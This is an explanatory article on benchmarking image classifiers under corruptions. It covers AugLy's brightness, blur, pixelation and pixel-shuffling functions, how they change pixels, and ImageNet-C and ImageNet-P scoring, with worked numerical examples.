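# Testing image classifiers with brightness, blur, pixelation and shuffling: corruption benchmarks built with AugLy and similar tools

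## What is an image-corruption benchmark, and what is AugLy?

An image-corruption benchmark measures how much accuracy an image classifier loses when its input gets worse in a simple, known way. The tester applies one alteration, such as brightening, blurring or pixelating, to a set of labeled pictures and compares the classifier's mistakes on the altered pictures with its mistakes on the originals. AugLy, which Meta released in 2021, is one of several code libraries that supply the alterations.

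An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It receives the picture as a grid of numbers, with one number per pixel for a gray image and three for a color image, and computes a score for every class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which have a very large number of adjustable values. During training, an algorithm adjusts these values using a collection of labeled images, the training set, until most of the predictions are correct. Developers keep a second labeled collection, the test set, out of training. Accuracy is the share of test images that the trained network labels correctly. When there are many classes, researchers often also report top-5 accuracy, the share of test images for which the correct class is among the five with the highest scores.

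Because a test set is a sample, an accuracy of p measured on n images has a sampling error of about √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% accuracy, the error is 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 images and 1.9 points with 250. In a set of 250 images, a one-point difference in accuracy is two or three images.

The usual test set comes from the same source as the training set, so both are samples from one distribution. Images in real use may come from a cheaper camera, be taken in bad light or have been compressed twice. Such a difference between training and test images is called a distribution shift. Natural shifts tend to change many things at once, and new photographs have to be labelled. A corruption benchmark creates the shift by deliberately altering existing images, so the tester knows what changed and each image keeps its original label.

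The original label makes sense only while a person could still recognize the picture. In *AugLy*, Papakipos and Bitton (2022) chose settings for their own tests that made the change very noticeable but left the content recognizable to the eye. Well beyond that point, the label only records what the original image showed. A photograph of a dog with all its pixels scattered at random is still labeled "dog", though nobody could tell.

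### The datasets and the models

Three datasets come up again and again in this work.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Image size in pixels | Training and test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 28 × 28, gray | 60,000 and 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | 32 × 32, color | 50,000 and 10,000 |
| ImageNet | Photographs of objects and animals, including over 100 dog breeds | 1,000 | Varies; usually cropped to 224 × 224, color | About 1.28 million and 50,000 |

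ImageNet here means the 1,000-class version from the ImageNet competition. Papakipos and Bitton note that its official test set is not available for download. Researchers therefore commonly test on the 50,000 validation images.

A standard ImageNet crop has 64 times as many pixels as an MNIST digit and 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture. Random guessing gets 10% of the answers right on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 0.1% on ImageNet. MNIST is easy enough that networks passed 99% on it in the 1990s, and people still use it mainly because a model for it trains in minutes.

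Most of the classifiers are one of three kinds. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image, so its early layers respond to local patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and mixes information between all the patches in every layer, however far apart they are. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from images paired with captions, and classifies a picture by choosing the best match from several written descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a truck".

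### Augmentation, corruption and adversarial perturbation

All three of these terms refer to altering an image, and people mix them up constantly.

Developers use augmentation in training. They flip, crop or recolor training images to teach the network to ignore such changes and to get more examples from a limited collection. Corruption can use the same code, but it is applied to test images, and the tester uses the same operation whichever model is being tested. Papers don't always make this distinction. Papakipos and Bitton use "augmentation" for every operation in their library, including those they apply only to test images.

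An adversarial perturbation is aimed at a particular model. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, which introduced the ImageNet-C test suite, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) describe an adversarial image as a clean image with a small distortion carefully crafted to confuse a classifier. They complain that work on such attacks became so popular that people often treated "robustness" and "adversarial robustness" as the same thing.

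Their formulas make the difference exact. Let f be the classifier, and let x be an image and y its correct label, drawn at random from the distribution that also supplied the training images. Ordinary accuracy, or clean accuracy, is the probability of a correct prediction:

P[ f(x) = y ]

Now take a collection C of corruptions, each with a weight that approximates how often it occurs in the world, and draw one of them, c. Corruption robustness is the expected accuracy over that draw, an average case:

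E over c in C of P[ f(c(x)) = y ]

For adversarial robustness a minimum replaces the average. Here δ is a change to the pixel values, and b is a small budget that limits its size:

min over ‖δ‖ < b of P[ f(x + δ) = y ]

Taken literally, this last line uses the single worst δ for every image. Attackers usually do better by computing a new δ for each image, which moves the minimum inside the probability and can only lower the result.

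Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of clean images and on 90%, 85%, 75% and 50% of them under four corruptions of equal weight. Its average-case accuracy is 75%. The lowest of the four figures, 50%, is not its adversarial accuracy, because an attacker is not limited to those four corruptions. If a network has no special defense, small tailored changes that a person would hardly notice can push its accuracy close to zero. Resistance to such changes does not guarantee resistance to heavy blur, which lies far outside the budget b.

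The average depends on which corruptions are in C and how they are weighted. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted corruptions that occur often in natural images, and three of the four operations treated here would qualify: daylight varies, lenses go out of focus, and people enlarge low-resolution pictures. Pixel shuffling, which moves a chosen fraction of the pixels to random positions, has no everyday cause. It tests what a classifier relies on, and the tester decides how much weight, if any, to give it in an average.

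Social media users who try to evade moderation do something between blind corruption and a tailored attack. *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) describes a user who uploads a forbidden image, learns at once that the platform has blocked it, changes it slightly and tries again. Any phone can make these edits, but the user keeps whichever one works, and so is searching C for the corruption the system handles worst. The system's average performance over C would therefore overstate how well it resists this user. AugLy comes out of this setting, which probably explains why the workshop version of Papakipos and Bitton's paper is titled *AugLy Data Augmentations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), although the library's transformations are not tailored to any one model.

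### Where AugLy came from

Zoë Papakipos and Joanna Bitton wrote AugLy at Meta, then called Facebook, which released it on 17 June 2021. The library has over 100 transformations for audio, images, text and video. According to the company's announcement, Meta AI's *AugLy* (2021), the selection is based on what its staff had seen people do to content on its platforms, sometimes to get past automatic filters. One function pastes a picture into a mock-up of a social media app, so that it looks like a reshared screenshot. Others add emoji or a meme's caption bar. Brightness, blur and pixelation are generic functions of a kind that other libraries had offered for years.

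AugLy can also return a record of what it did to a file, including an intensity value for the transformation. Papakipos and Bitton describe this value as a notion of strength computed from the parameters. It is useful for sorting results, but it reflects only the setting, and the same setting can degrade different pictures by very different amounts.

Meta used AugLy for training as well as testing. It trained SimSearchNet, a convolutional network that finds near-exact copies of known images, on AugLy's output, and this use in training is augmentation in the strict sense. The best-documented use of AugLy is DISC21, a public dataset for copy detection, the task of deciding whether one image is an edited copy of another. Papakipos and Bitton report that the dataset's makers built it with AugLy. It has a reference collection of 1 million images. Douze and colleagues count 20,000 query images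 that have a match in that collection and another 80,000 that don't. The imbalance is deliberate, because most uploads to a real platform are not copies of any image on its list of known images.

Douze and colleagues set the strength of their edits by measuring their effect on existing detection methods, an approach that is also relevant to corruption benchmarks. While assembling the dataset, they kept running those methods on it and calibrated the edits until the methods scored between 10% and 40%. The competition on this dataset had over 200 participants in its final phase, according to *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (2022). Researchers still use the data, for example in *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (2026).

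AugLy's other well-known use was to test deepfake detectors, programs that try to tell whether a video shows a swapped face. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) presents over 100,000 clips made from footage of 3,426 paid actors, with hidden test videos for ranking the entries to a public contest. Before AugLy was public, Meta used it to test the entries' robustness, and Papakipos and Bitton write that the results influenced which entries finished in the top five.

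Dolhansky and colleagues did not count a fake video and an altered copy of it as two videos, because such alterations are trivial to add. The same rule is worth using when testing image classifiers. A suite that applies four transformations at five strengths to 10,000 test images contains 200,000 files but only 10,000 independent pictures.

### AugLy among similar libraries

Papakipos and Bitton compared four image libraries in 2022. AugLy had 34 image functions, torchvision (the image library of the PyTorch framework) had 28, Albumentations had 54 and imgaug had 179. The other three were meant mainly for training, and none could overlay text, emoji or a screenshot frame. However, AugLy was often slower, taking 0.097 seconds for a blur that took Albumentations 0.005 seconds. In the timing comparison, imgaug was the only other library with a counterpart to AugLy's pixelization.

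Speed matters little for a benchmark, because its makers can alter the images once and store them. Maintenance matters more, and AugLy gets little of it. RepositoryStats dates the latest release, version 1.0.0, to 29 March 2022, and the package page by Bitton and Papakipos still listed that version in November 2026. The code has changed since that release, and an Ecosyste.ms record from April 2025 dates the last change to 28 February 2025. The lack of new releases has one advantage for someone building a test suite, which is that version 1.0.0 means the same code this year as last. The packages AugLy depends on do change, though, so a careful tester also records their versions or publishes the altered images.

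Two of the alternatives are no better maintained. The last version listed in piwheels' *imgaug* dates from February 2020. The maintainer of Albumentations announced in Albumentations Changelog+'s *Albumentations 2025-07-03* (2025) that he had stopped maintaining it after finding that sponsorship covered 2.5% of his living expenses. He moved to a successor, AlbumentationsX, which companies must either pay for or use under a license that requires them to open-source their own code. The successor is active, and Albumentations' *Release 2.4.6* (2026) dates from September.

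### Two uses of a test suite

Testers can compare models on one dataset with a fixed set of corruptions at fixed strengths, because every model receives exactly the same altered files. A blur with a radius of 2 pixels changes a CIFAR-10 picture in the same way for every model, so the tester only has to avoid settings so weak that no model does worse or so strong that every model is just guessing.

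Testers also want to compare fragility across datasets, for instance whether blur hurts a digit classifier more than a photograph classifier. However, the same blur setting can affect the two datasets differently. A radius of 2 pixels is 1/14 of the width of an MNIST image but only 1/112 of the width of an ImageNet crop. If the digit classifier loses more accuracy, it may be more fragile or it may have faced heavier blur, and testers can't tell which from the accuracy losses alone. They need to match the strengths by choosing a separate setting for each dataset so that the resulting shifts are equal by some stated measure.

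## What do brightness, blur, pixelation and shuffling do to the pixels?

To match strengths across datasets, a tester has to know what each setting does to a picture. In AugLy, each of the four operations is a function with one number that sets its strength. The package reference for AugLy gives these parameters and defaults:

| Operation | Function and parameter | Value that changes nothing | Default |
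|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | brightness(factor) | 1 | 1 |
| Blur | blur(radius) | 0 | 2 |
| Pixelation | pixelization(ratio) | 1 | 1 |
| Pixel shuffling | shuffle_pixels(factor, seed) | 0 | 1, with seed 10 |

With their default arguments, AugLy's brightness and pixelization functions return the original picture, blur softens it, and shuffle_pixels scrambles it completely. A larger radius means more blur, but a smaller ratio means more pixelation, and a brightness factor changes the picture when it is either above or below 1. AugLy also offers each operation as a class with a setting p, the probability of applying it. In a test, p should stay at its default of 1, or some of the "altered" images will be originals.

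AugLy's image functions run on Pillow, the standard Python image library, which is still called PIL in code. Papakipos and Bitton suspect that Albumentations is faster because it works on plain arrays of numbers. They kept PIL because it fits easily into torchvision and makes the code more readable. AugLy's *Image* guide describes a wrapper that converts images stored as arrays, as MNIST and CIFAR-10 images often are, so that AugLy can use them.

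A grayscale image with 16 pixels is enough to show all four operations. Each pixel is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). In this example, the left half is dark with a lighter speck, and the right half is bright with a small checkered pattern at the top.

| Row | Original | Brightness, factor 1.5 | Blur, radius about 0.7 | Pixelation, ratio 0.5 | Shuffling, factor 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
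| 1 | 32, 32, 192, 128 | 48, 48, 255, 192 | 32, 68, 132, 152 | 32, 32, 160, 160 | 192, 32, 224, 128 |
| 2 | 32, 32, 128, 192 | 48, 48, 192, 255 | 36, 70, 130, 164 | 32, 32, 160, 160 | 32, 32, 128, 192 |
| 3 | 32, 96, 160, 160 | 48, 144, 240, 240 | 40, 78, 138, 176 | 48, 48, 176, 176 | 32, 32, 160, 160 |
| 4 | 32, 32, 160, 224 | 48, 48, 240, 255 | 36, 72, 144, 196 | 48, 48, 176, 176 | 32, 32, 160, 96 |

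### Brightness

The brightness function multiplies every pixel value x by the factor b and cuts off anything above the maximum:

x′ = min(255, b · x), as a whole number

*2D intensity transforms*, the manual for the image library Kornia, gives the same multiplication as torchvision's formula, so a factor of 1.5 should have the same effect in AugLy and torchvision.

In the example, 32 becomes 48 and 160 becomes 240. The two pixels at 192 would become 288 and the one at 224 would become 336, but all three are clipped to 255. Dividing the result by 1.5 restores the other 13 pixels exactly. The three clipped pixels come back as 170, and the altered image doesn't show which of them was originally brighter.

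A brightness factor b above 1 loses information only through clipping, which sets every pixel value above 255/b to 255. Different values below that cutoff stay different, and black pixels stay black at any factor. A factor of 1.5 clips everything above 170 and a factor of 2 clips everything above 127, so the loss depends on how much of the picture was already bright.

Darkening an image loses information through rounding rather than by clipping values at the maximum. A brightness factor of 0.5 maps 256 gray levels to about 128, so neighboring levels merge. The picture still looks complete to a person, though dim, and doubling the values gives a close copy of the original. A factor of 0 makes the whole image black, and the original can't be recovered from it.

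A color picture has three values per pixel, and the brightness function treats each one separately, which can change the color as well as the brightness. An orange pixel with red 240, green 140 and blue 40 turns yellowish at a factor of 1.5, because red stops at the maximum of 255 while green rises to 210 and blue to 60. If a classifier does worse on strongly brightened photographs, these color changes may be part of the reason.

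### Blur

AugLy's blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve, so close neighbors count for more than distant ones. For the pixel in row r and column c:

x′(r, c) = Σ w(i, j) · x(r + i, c + j), where w(i, j) is proportional to exp(−(i² + j²) / 2σ²)

The sum runs over the offsets i and j, and the weights add up to 1. The radius that the tester sets is σ.

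Pillow's Gaussian blur takes a "radius", a misleading name for the standard deviation of the curve, because the blur also includes pixels beyond that distance. With a radius of 2, a pixel two steps away has 61% of the central pixel's weight, and a pixel four steps away has 14%. Pillow's box blur weights all pixels in a square equally, and its radius is the distance the square extends from its central pixel, so a radius of 1 covers nine pixels. A box blur with a radius of 2 has a standard deviation of only 1.4 pixels, so it softens the picture noticeably less than a Gaussian blur with a radius of 2.

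Pillow approximates the bell curve with a series of box-like averages, so another library set to the same σ can produce slightly different pixels.

The blurred column in the table uses a simple kernel that is easy to work by hand. The central pixel has weight 4, its four direct neighbors weight 2 and its four diagonal neighbors weight 1, all divided by 16. This kernel has a standard deviation of 0.71 pixels. Beyond the border, the nearest edge pixel repeats. For the pixel in row 2, column 2, the sum is:

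(1·32 + 2·32 + 1·192 + 2·32 + 4·32 + 2·128 + 1·32 + 2·96 + 1·160) / 16 = 1120 / 16 = 70

Pillow's values at a radius of 0.71 would differ somewhat because its kernel has a different shape, but the blur has the same kind of effect. In the top row, the step from the dark half to the bright half shrinks from 160 levels to 64, and the checkered pattern is gone. The average of all 16 pixels is still 104.

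Blur removes fine detail first, and the amount follows from a formula. If a picture contains smooth stripes that repeat every P pixels, a Gaussian blur multiplies their contrast by

exp(−2π²σ² / P²)

At AugLy's default blur radius of 2, stripes that repeat every 16 pixels keep 73% of their contrast. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels keep 0.7%, so even those ranging from full black to full white end up less than two gray levels apart.

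A Gaussian blur is reversible in theory, because the multiplier is never exactly zero and one could divide by it. The blurred values in the table all happen to be whole numbers, so solving 16 linear equations would recover the original exactly. In real files, rounding adds a small error to each pixel, and the division enlarges that error along with the lost detail. Even with the gentle kernel used here, reversing the blur would magnify errors in the finest pattern about 47 times. At a radius of 2, the fine stripes are smaller than the rounding error, so deblurring software has to estimate them from what pictures usually look like.

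### Pixelation

AugLy's pixelization function shrinks the picture to a given fraction of its width and height, then enlarges it to the old size. With a ratio of 1/k and plain averaging, every k × k block of pixels takes on its mean:

x′(r, c) = mean of x over the k × k block that contains (r, c)

At a ratio of 0.5, the example splits into four blocks. The upper right block, which contains the checkered pattern, has a mean of (192 + 128 + 128 + 192) / 4 = 160, so it becomes flat gray. In the lower left block, the speck of 96 disappears and the whole block becomes 48, slightly lighter than the speck's original surroundings.

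This loss can't be reversed even in theory, because sixteen numbers have become four and many different images would have given the same four. A block with a uniform value of 160 could have started as a checkerboard, a vertical edge or plain gray. In general, the fraction of independent values that remains is the square of the ratio. At a ratio of 0.1, an ImageNet crop goes from 224 × 224 pixels to 22 × 22, about 1% of the original number. Ratios above 1 have no noticeable effect, according to AugLy's reference, because the function then enlarges the picture first and loses no detail when it shrinks it back.

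Resizing an image requires a rule for computing the new pixels, called a resampling filter. The AugLy reference doesn't name the filters that pixelization uses, and the choice affects the result. If the shrinking step kept the lower right pixel of each block instead of averaging, the four blocks would be 32, 192, 32 and 224, and the last would be 48 levels brighter than in the table. If the enlarging step interpolated smoothly, the picture would be soft, with no visible blocks, and much closer to a blur. Testers who publish a pixelation result should state the filters or, more simply, publish the altered images.

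Blur and pixelation both remove fine detail, but pixelation also adds sharp horizontal and vertical edges at the borders between blocks. In the example, pixelation creates a straight step from 32 to 48 across the dark half, where the original had one speck. A classifier's early layers respond to edges, so the new edges could cause errors, as could the missing detail.

### Pixel shuffling

The shuffle_pixels function picks a random share of the pixels and redistributes them among their own positions. Each pixel moves as a unit and keeps its color. If π is a random reordering of the selected positions that leaves all other positions alone, then:

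x′(p) = x(π(p)) for every position p

With a factor of 0.25, the function selects 4 of the 16 pixels in the example. Here the 192 in the top row moves to the upper left corner, the 224 in the lower right corner moves to where the 192 was, the speck of 96 moves to the lower right corner, and the 32 in the upper left corner moves to where the speck was.

The altered image contains the same 16 numbers as the original in a different arrangement, so its average, its darkest and brightest values and its histogram (the count of pixels at each level) are unchanged. A program that used only the overall mix of colors would give the same answer for both images, even at a factor of 1.

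According to AugLy's reference, the share of pixels that move is below the stated factor, because some selected pixels can stay where they are. The difference is negligible in any real image, since a random reordering leaves one item in place on average, whether there are 4 items or 50,000. Pixels of equal value reduce the effect far more, because exchanging them changes nothing. In the example, seven of the 16 pixels have the value 32. For the same reason, a given factor does less visible damage to a picture with a large plain background.

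Anyone who knows the factor, the image size and the seed (the number that starts the random generator) can repeat the selection and put every pixel back exactly. Without the seed, a complete shuffle of just 16 pixels has about 21 trillion possible orders, and a photograph has far too many to search. A light shuffle is easier to repair because most of the pixels around a displaced one are still in place and show roughly what belongs there.

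The default seed is always 10, so all pictures of the same size get the same rearrangement unless the tester changes the seed. A suite of 10,000 such images tests only one rearrangement. If it happens to spare the middle of the frame, where the object usually is, the model will score better than it should. A model trained on images with the same rearrangement could also learn to handle that one and fail on every other. Giving each image its own seed and recording the seeds avoids both problems and keeps the suite reproducible.

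### Repeating and combining operations

AugLy's Compose class applies several transformations in order, and the effect of repeating an operation depends on which one it is. Two blurs with a radius of 2 equal one blur with a radius of about 2.8, because the squares of the radii add. Brightness factors multiply, so applying 1.5 twice is the same as applying 2.25 once, apart from rounding. Pixelating again at the same ratio changes nothing if the blocks divide the image evenly and the filters average within blocks, because each block is already a single color.

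Test photographs are rarely perfectly sharp, so the rule for combining blurs applies even when a suite blurs each picture only once. If poor focus has already softened a picture as much as a blur of radius 3 would, AugLy's blur of radius 2 brings the total only to 3.6.

The order of the operations can also matter. For blur and brightness, it matters only because of clipping. In the example's lower right corner, blurring first gives 196, and then brightening by a factor of 1.5 gives 255 after clipping. Brightening first and then blurring gives 248. Order matters much more with shuffling. A full shuffle followed by a heavy blur leaves nearly uniform gray, while a heavy blur followed by a full shuffle leaves random speckles.

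### The same names in ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C, the suite by Hendrycks and Dietterich, also tests brightness, blur and pixelation, but some of its tests change the pixels differently. YAMLE, a machine-learning library, contains a readable copy of the suite's code, adapted for images of any size.

ImageNet-C's brightness function converts the picture from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value, where "value" is the largest of the three color numbers. It then adds a constant to the value, clips the result and converts the picture back. For pictures more than 64 pixels wide, the constant ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. All the constants are positive, so the function never darkens a picture.

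ImageNet-C brightens by adding a constant, which affects shadows differently from AugLy's multiplication. With a constant of 0.3, every pixel in the gray example gains 76.5 levels, except the three brightest, which stop at 255. Pixels at 32 rise to about 108 and those at 160 to about 236, so the difference between them stays at 128. AugLy's factor of 1.5 raises the same two values to 48 and 240, widening the difference to 192. ImageNet-C's version makes a photograph look washed out and turns black into dark gray, while AugLy's leaves black unchanged and makes the bright parts glare. The orange pixel from earlier keeps its hue in ImageNet-C, ending at about 255, 149 and 43, because clipping the value scales all three colors together.

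Pixelation is the closest match, because ImageNet-C shrinks and enlarges the picture with a box filter, which produces the plain block averages shown in the table whenever the sizes divide evenly. The ratios for larger pictures go from 0.6 down to 0.25. At 0.6 the sizes don't divide evenly, since a 224-pixel row shrinks to 134 pixels. When the row is enlarged again, 90 of those pixels fill two columns each and the other 44 fill one, so the blocks are uneven and some are a single pixel.

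"Blur" is the most ambiguous of the names. The package PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions* lists five kinds, and YAMLE's code shows how each one works:

| Name in ImageNet-C | What the function averages | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | All nearby pixels, with bell-curve weights | General softness |
| Defocus blur | All pixels in a disk, with nearly equal weights | A lens out of focus |
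| Motion blur | Pixels along a line at a random angle | A moving camera |
| Zoom blur | The picture and enlarged copies of itself | A camera moving toward the scene |
| Glass blur | Nearby pixels, after displacing them at random | A view through frosted glass |

Gaussian blur is the only ImageNet-C blur that matches AugLy's blur function, and it is one of four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich kept out of their main set of 15. Published blur results on ImageNet-C usually refer to the four kinds of blur in the main set.

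Radius settings also aren't directly comparable between these blurs. In defocus blur, the radius is the distance from the center of a disk to its edge, and it ranges from 3 to 10 pixels for larger pictures. A disk's standard deviation in each direction is half its radius, so a defocus radius of 4 spreads light about as far as a Gaussian radius of 2. Motion blur softens edges perpendicular to the movement but barely affects edges parallel to it. Zoom blur leaves the center of the frame fairly sharp and smears the borders outward, using copies of the picture enlarged by up to 30% at the strongest setting.

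Glass blur combines blur with shuffling. The function smooths the picture with a Gaussian, swaps nearby pixels and smooths the picture again. At the strongest setting for larger pictures, it makes two rounds of swaps, each between pixels at most four apart in each direction. This ruins fine texture but leaves a dog's outline in place. AugLy's shuffle can move a pixel anywhere in the image, so a full shuffle destroys the outline too.

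The displacement step also differs between two versions of the test. The original loop, which YAMLE keeps as a comment, visits the pixels one at a time and is supposed to swap each with a random neighbor. On a color picture, it copies the neighbor's color instead, because the code overwrites the pixel's old color before the neighbor can receive it. YAMLE replaced the loop with a faster one that moves all the pixels at once. In that version two pixels can choose the same partner, so some colors appear twice and others vanish. Both functions are named glass_blur and have the same settings for larger pictures. The final smoothing probably hides most of the difference, but scores from the two aren't strictly results on the same test.

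### AugLy's intensity values

Blur takes a radius in pixels, brightness takes a multiplier, and pixelation and shuffling each take a fraction. Lowering the fraction strengthens pixelation but weakens shuffling. AugLy's intensity functions convert these parameters into a strength value that the library can record for each altered file.

For operations that change a picture's size, AugLy's reference defines intensity as the area cut off or added, as a percentage of the larger of the old and new areas, so it can't exceed 100. Cropping a picture to half its width and half its height scores 75. The function calculates this from the picture's recorded sizes before and after the operation.

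The intensity functions for brightness and shuffling use only a factor, the one for blur uses only a radius, and the one for pixelation uses only a ratio. None of them receives the image, so a given setting always gets the same intensity. The reference lists the inputs and shows that each function returns one number, but it gives no formulas.

In a second 4 × 4 image, all 16 pixels are 100. Blurring doesn't change it, because the average of equal numbers is the same number. Pixelating or shuffling doesn't change it either. AugLy would still report the same intensities for this image as for the one in the table, where the same settings erased a pattern or moved a bright pixel into a dark corner. Brightening raises every pixel from 100 to 150 without clipping, so dividing by 1.5 restores the image.

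The common scale doesn't make different operations comparable either. Each operation has its own rule for calculating intensity, so a blur and a shuffle with equal intensities don't necessarily remove the same amount of information or make images equally hard to classify. Even for a single operation, intensity doesn't depend on image size, so a blur radius of 2 has the same intensity on an MNIST digit as on an ImageNet crop.

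## How are the transformations turned into a scored test?

AugLy's intensity values don't show whether a given blur is harder for a classifier than a given shuffle. Hendrycks and Dietterich addressed the same problem in their scoring for ImageNet-C by comparing each model's errors on a corruption with those of one reference model on the same pictures.

### Building ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They chose five settings for each type, numbered from 1 (mildest) to 5. Each combination of type and setting produces an altered copy of the whole validation set, for a total of 75 copies. *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) calculates that these contain 3.75 million images.

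| Group | Corruptions in the test | Spare corruption for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Some corruptions are partly random, so each foggy photograph, for example, has its own fog cloud. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made versions of the benchmark for other image sizes and datasets, including CIFAR-10-C for CIFAR-10.

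The levels rank the settings of a single corruption, so the same level can be harder for one corruption than for another. AlexNet, the 2012 convolutional network used as the reference model, mislabels 43.5% of the clean images. Its average error over the five levels is 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise.

The spare corruptions give developers corrupted pictures for tuning. A developer who picks the best of ten training methods by their ImageNet-C scores has fitted the choice to the test, so the winner's score will be too good. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), ruled out training on any of the 75 test corruptions and allowed training on the spares. The 2019 version only discourages training on the test corruptions and asks researchers who do so to state it clearly.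 Ordinary cropping and mirroring are fine, and so are other distortions such as uniform noise.

However, the spare corruptions closely resemble the test corruptions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that a network trained with speckle noise, one of the spares, reached 46.4% accuracy on ImageNet-C, higher than almost all earlier methods. Three of the 15 test corruptions are also types of noise, so the paper also reports results without them.

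### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Let E(f, c, s) be the error rate of model f on corruption c at level s, and let B be the baseline model. The corruption error is the ratio of their summed errors:

CE(f, c) = Σ E(f, c, s) / Σ E(B, c, s), with both sums over s = 1 to 5

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower scores are better.

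The relative version uses the increase in error over clean images:

Relative CE(f, c) = Σ [E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean)] / Σ [E(B, c, s) − E(B, clean)]

The relative mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions. The following example uses the clean errors of AlexNet and ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network from 2015. The other numbers are invented.

| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum of levels 1–5 |
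|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline error, % | 43.5 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 350 |
| Model error, % | 23.9 | 30 | 35 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 245 |

The corruption error is 245 / 350 = 0.70. The relative score is:

(245 − 5 × 23.9) / (350 − 5 × 43.5) = 125.5 / 132.5 ≈ 0.95

The model makes 30% fewer mistakes than the baseline on the corrupted pictures, but it already had most of that advantage on clean images. Corruption raises its error by 25.1 points on average, almost as much as the 26.5 points for the baseline.

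To match the paper's tables, the relative formula has to subtract the clean error at all five levels. The paper prints the formula without brackets, so a reader might subtract the clean error only once, which would give 0.72 in this example.

The two scores can rank models differently. Going by the published scores, ResNet-50 mislabels about 55% of the pixelated pictures and the shallower ResNet-18 about 57%, so ResNet-50 has the better corruption error, 77% against 80%. But ResNet-50's error on clean images is 23.9%, while ResNet-18's is 30.2%. Pixelation therefore raises ResNet-50's error by about 31 points and ResNet-18's by only 27, which gives ResNet-18 the better relative score, 97% against 111%. Across all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 is likewise ahead on mCE (76.7% against 84.7%) but slightly behind on relative mCE (105.0% against 103.9%).

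mCE summarizes a model's total error on corrupted images, so it is the better measure for choosing a model that will have to classify them. Relative mCE measures how much corruption adds to a model's error, and it can be misleading on its own. A program that answered "goldfish" to every picture would be wrong 99.9% of the time with or without corruption. Its relative mCE would be zero, better than that of any real classifier, even though its mCE would be about 129%.

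### Flip probability on ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich made a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, to test whether predictions stay stable under small changes. It turns each validation image into short sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten kinds of change. In one, the picture slides sideways by a pixel per frame. The flip probability is the share of neighboring frames that get different predictions:

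FP = (number of changes in prediction) / (number of neighboring pairs)

The flip probability is the share of comparisons between consecutive frames in which the classifier's prediction changes. With 31 frames and three changes, it is 3 / 30 = 10%. In noise sequences the frames don't build on one another, so each later frame is compared with the clean first frame instead. Dividing each flip probability by AlexNet's for the same transformation and averaging over the ten transformations gives the mean flip rate.

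Flip probability doesn't depend on the correct label, so a model that labels a cat as a dog in all 31 frames has a flip probability of zero. Real models can also rank differently on stability and accuracy. VGG-19, another convolutional network, has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9% against 84.7%) but a better mean flip rate (66.9% against 72.8%).

### One change or several, and which seed

ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, apart from the light compression of the stored files, so a drop in accuracy has a known cause. Real pictures are often both dark and blurred, which is a reason to combine operations. Testing four operations separately at five strengths each requires 20 altered copies of the test set, but applying all four together at every mix of strengths requires 625, even in one fixed order.

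In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) use one number, σ, to control random changes in contrast and brightness, a random shift of the picture and added noise. This is convenient for their purpose, because they test methods that output a set of likely labels and need a shift they can increase smoothly. But it doesn't show which change caused an error. Raising σ can also alter the kind of change as well as its strength. Siahkali and colleagues draw the contrast factor from between 1 − 0.8σ and 1 + 0.8σ, and a negative factor turns a picture into its photographic negative. This can't happen at σ = 1, but at σ = 2, the highest value in their main MNIST results, about 19% of the draws are negative.

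Random operations also need a rule for seeds. If pixel shuffling uses a new random seed in every run, two models are tested on different images, and some of the difference between their scores is due to chance. In the worst case, each prediction has an even chance of being right or wrong depending on the shuffle. The scores from two runs of the same model would then typically differ by about 0.7 percentage points on 10,000 pictures and 4.5 points on 250.

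Giving each picture its own fixed seed avoids this. It also keeps the pictures from all being rearranged in the same way, as happens with AugLy's default seed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) uses such seeds to test satellite-image models, computing each one from a base number and the picture's position in the dataset.

### Before or after resizing and normalization

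Most classifiers accept only one image size, so a program resizes each picture first. If the tester blurs the picture before this step, the resizing changes the blur too. For example, shrinking a 500 × 375 pixel photograph until its short side is 256 pixels reduces a blur of radius 2 to a radius of about 1.4. Stripes that repeat every 8 pixels in the resized picture then keep 56% of their contrast, compared with 29% if the tester applies the same blur after shrinking.

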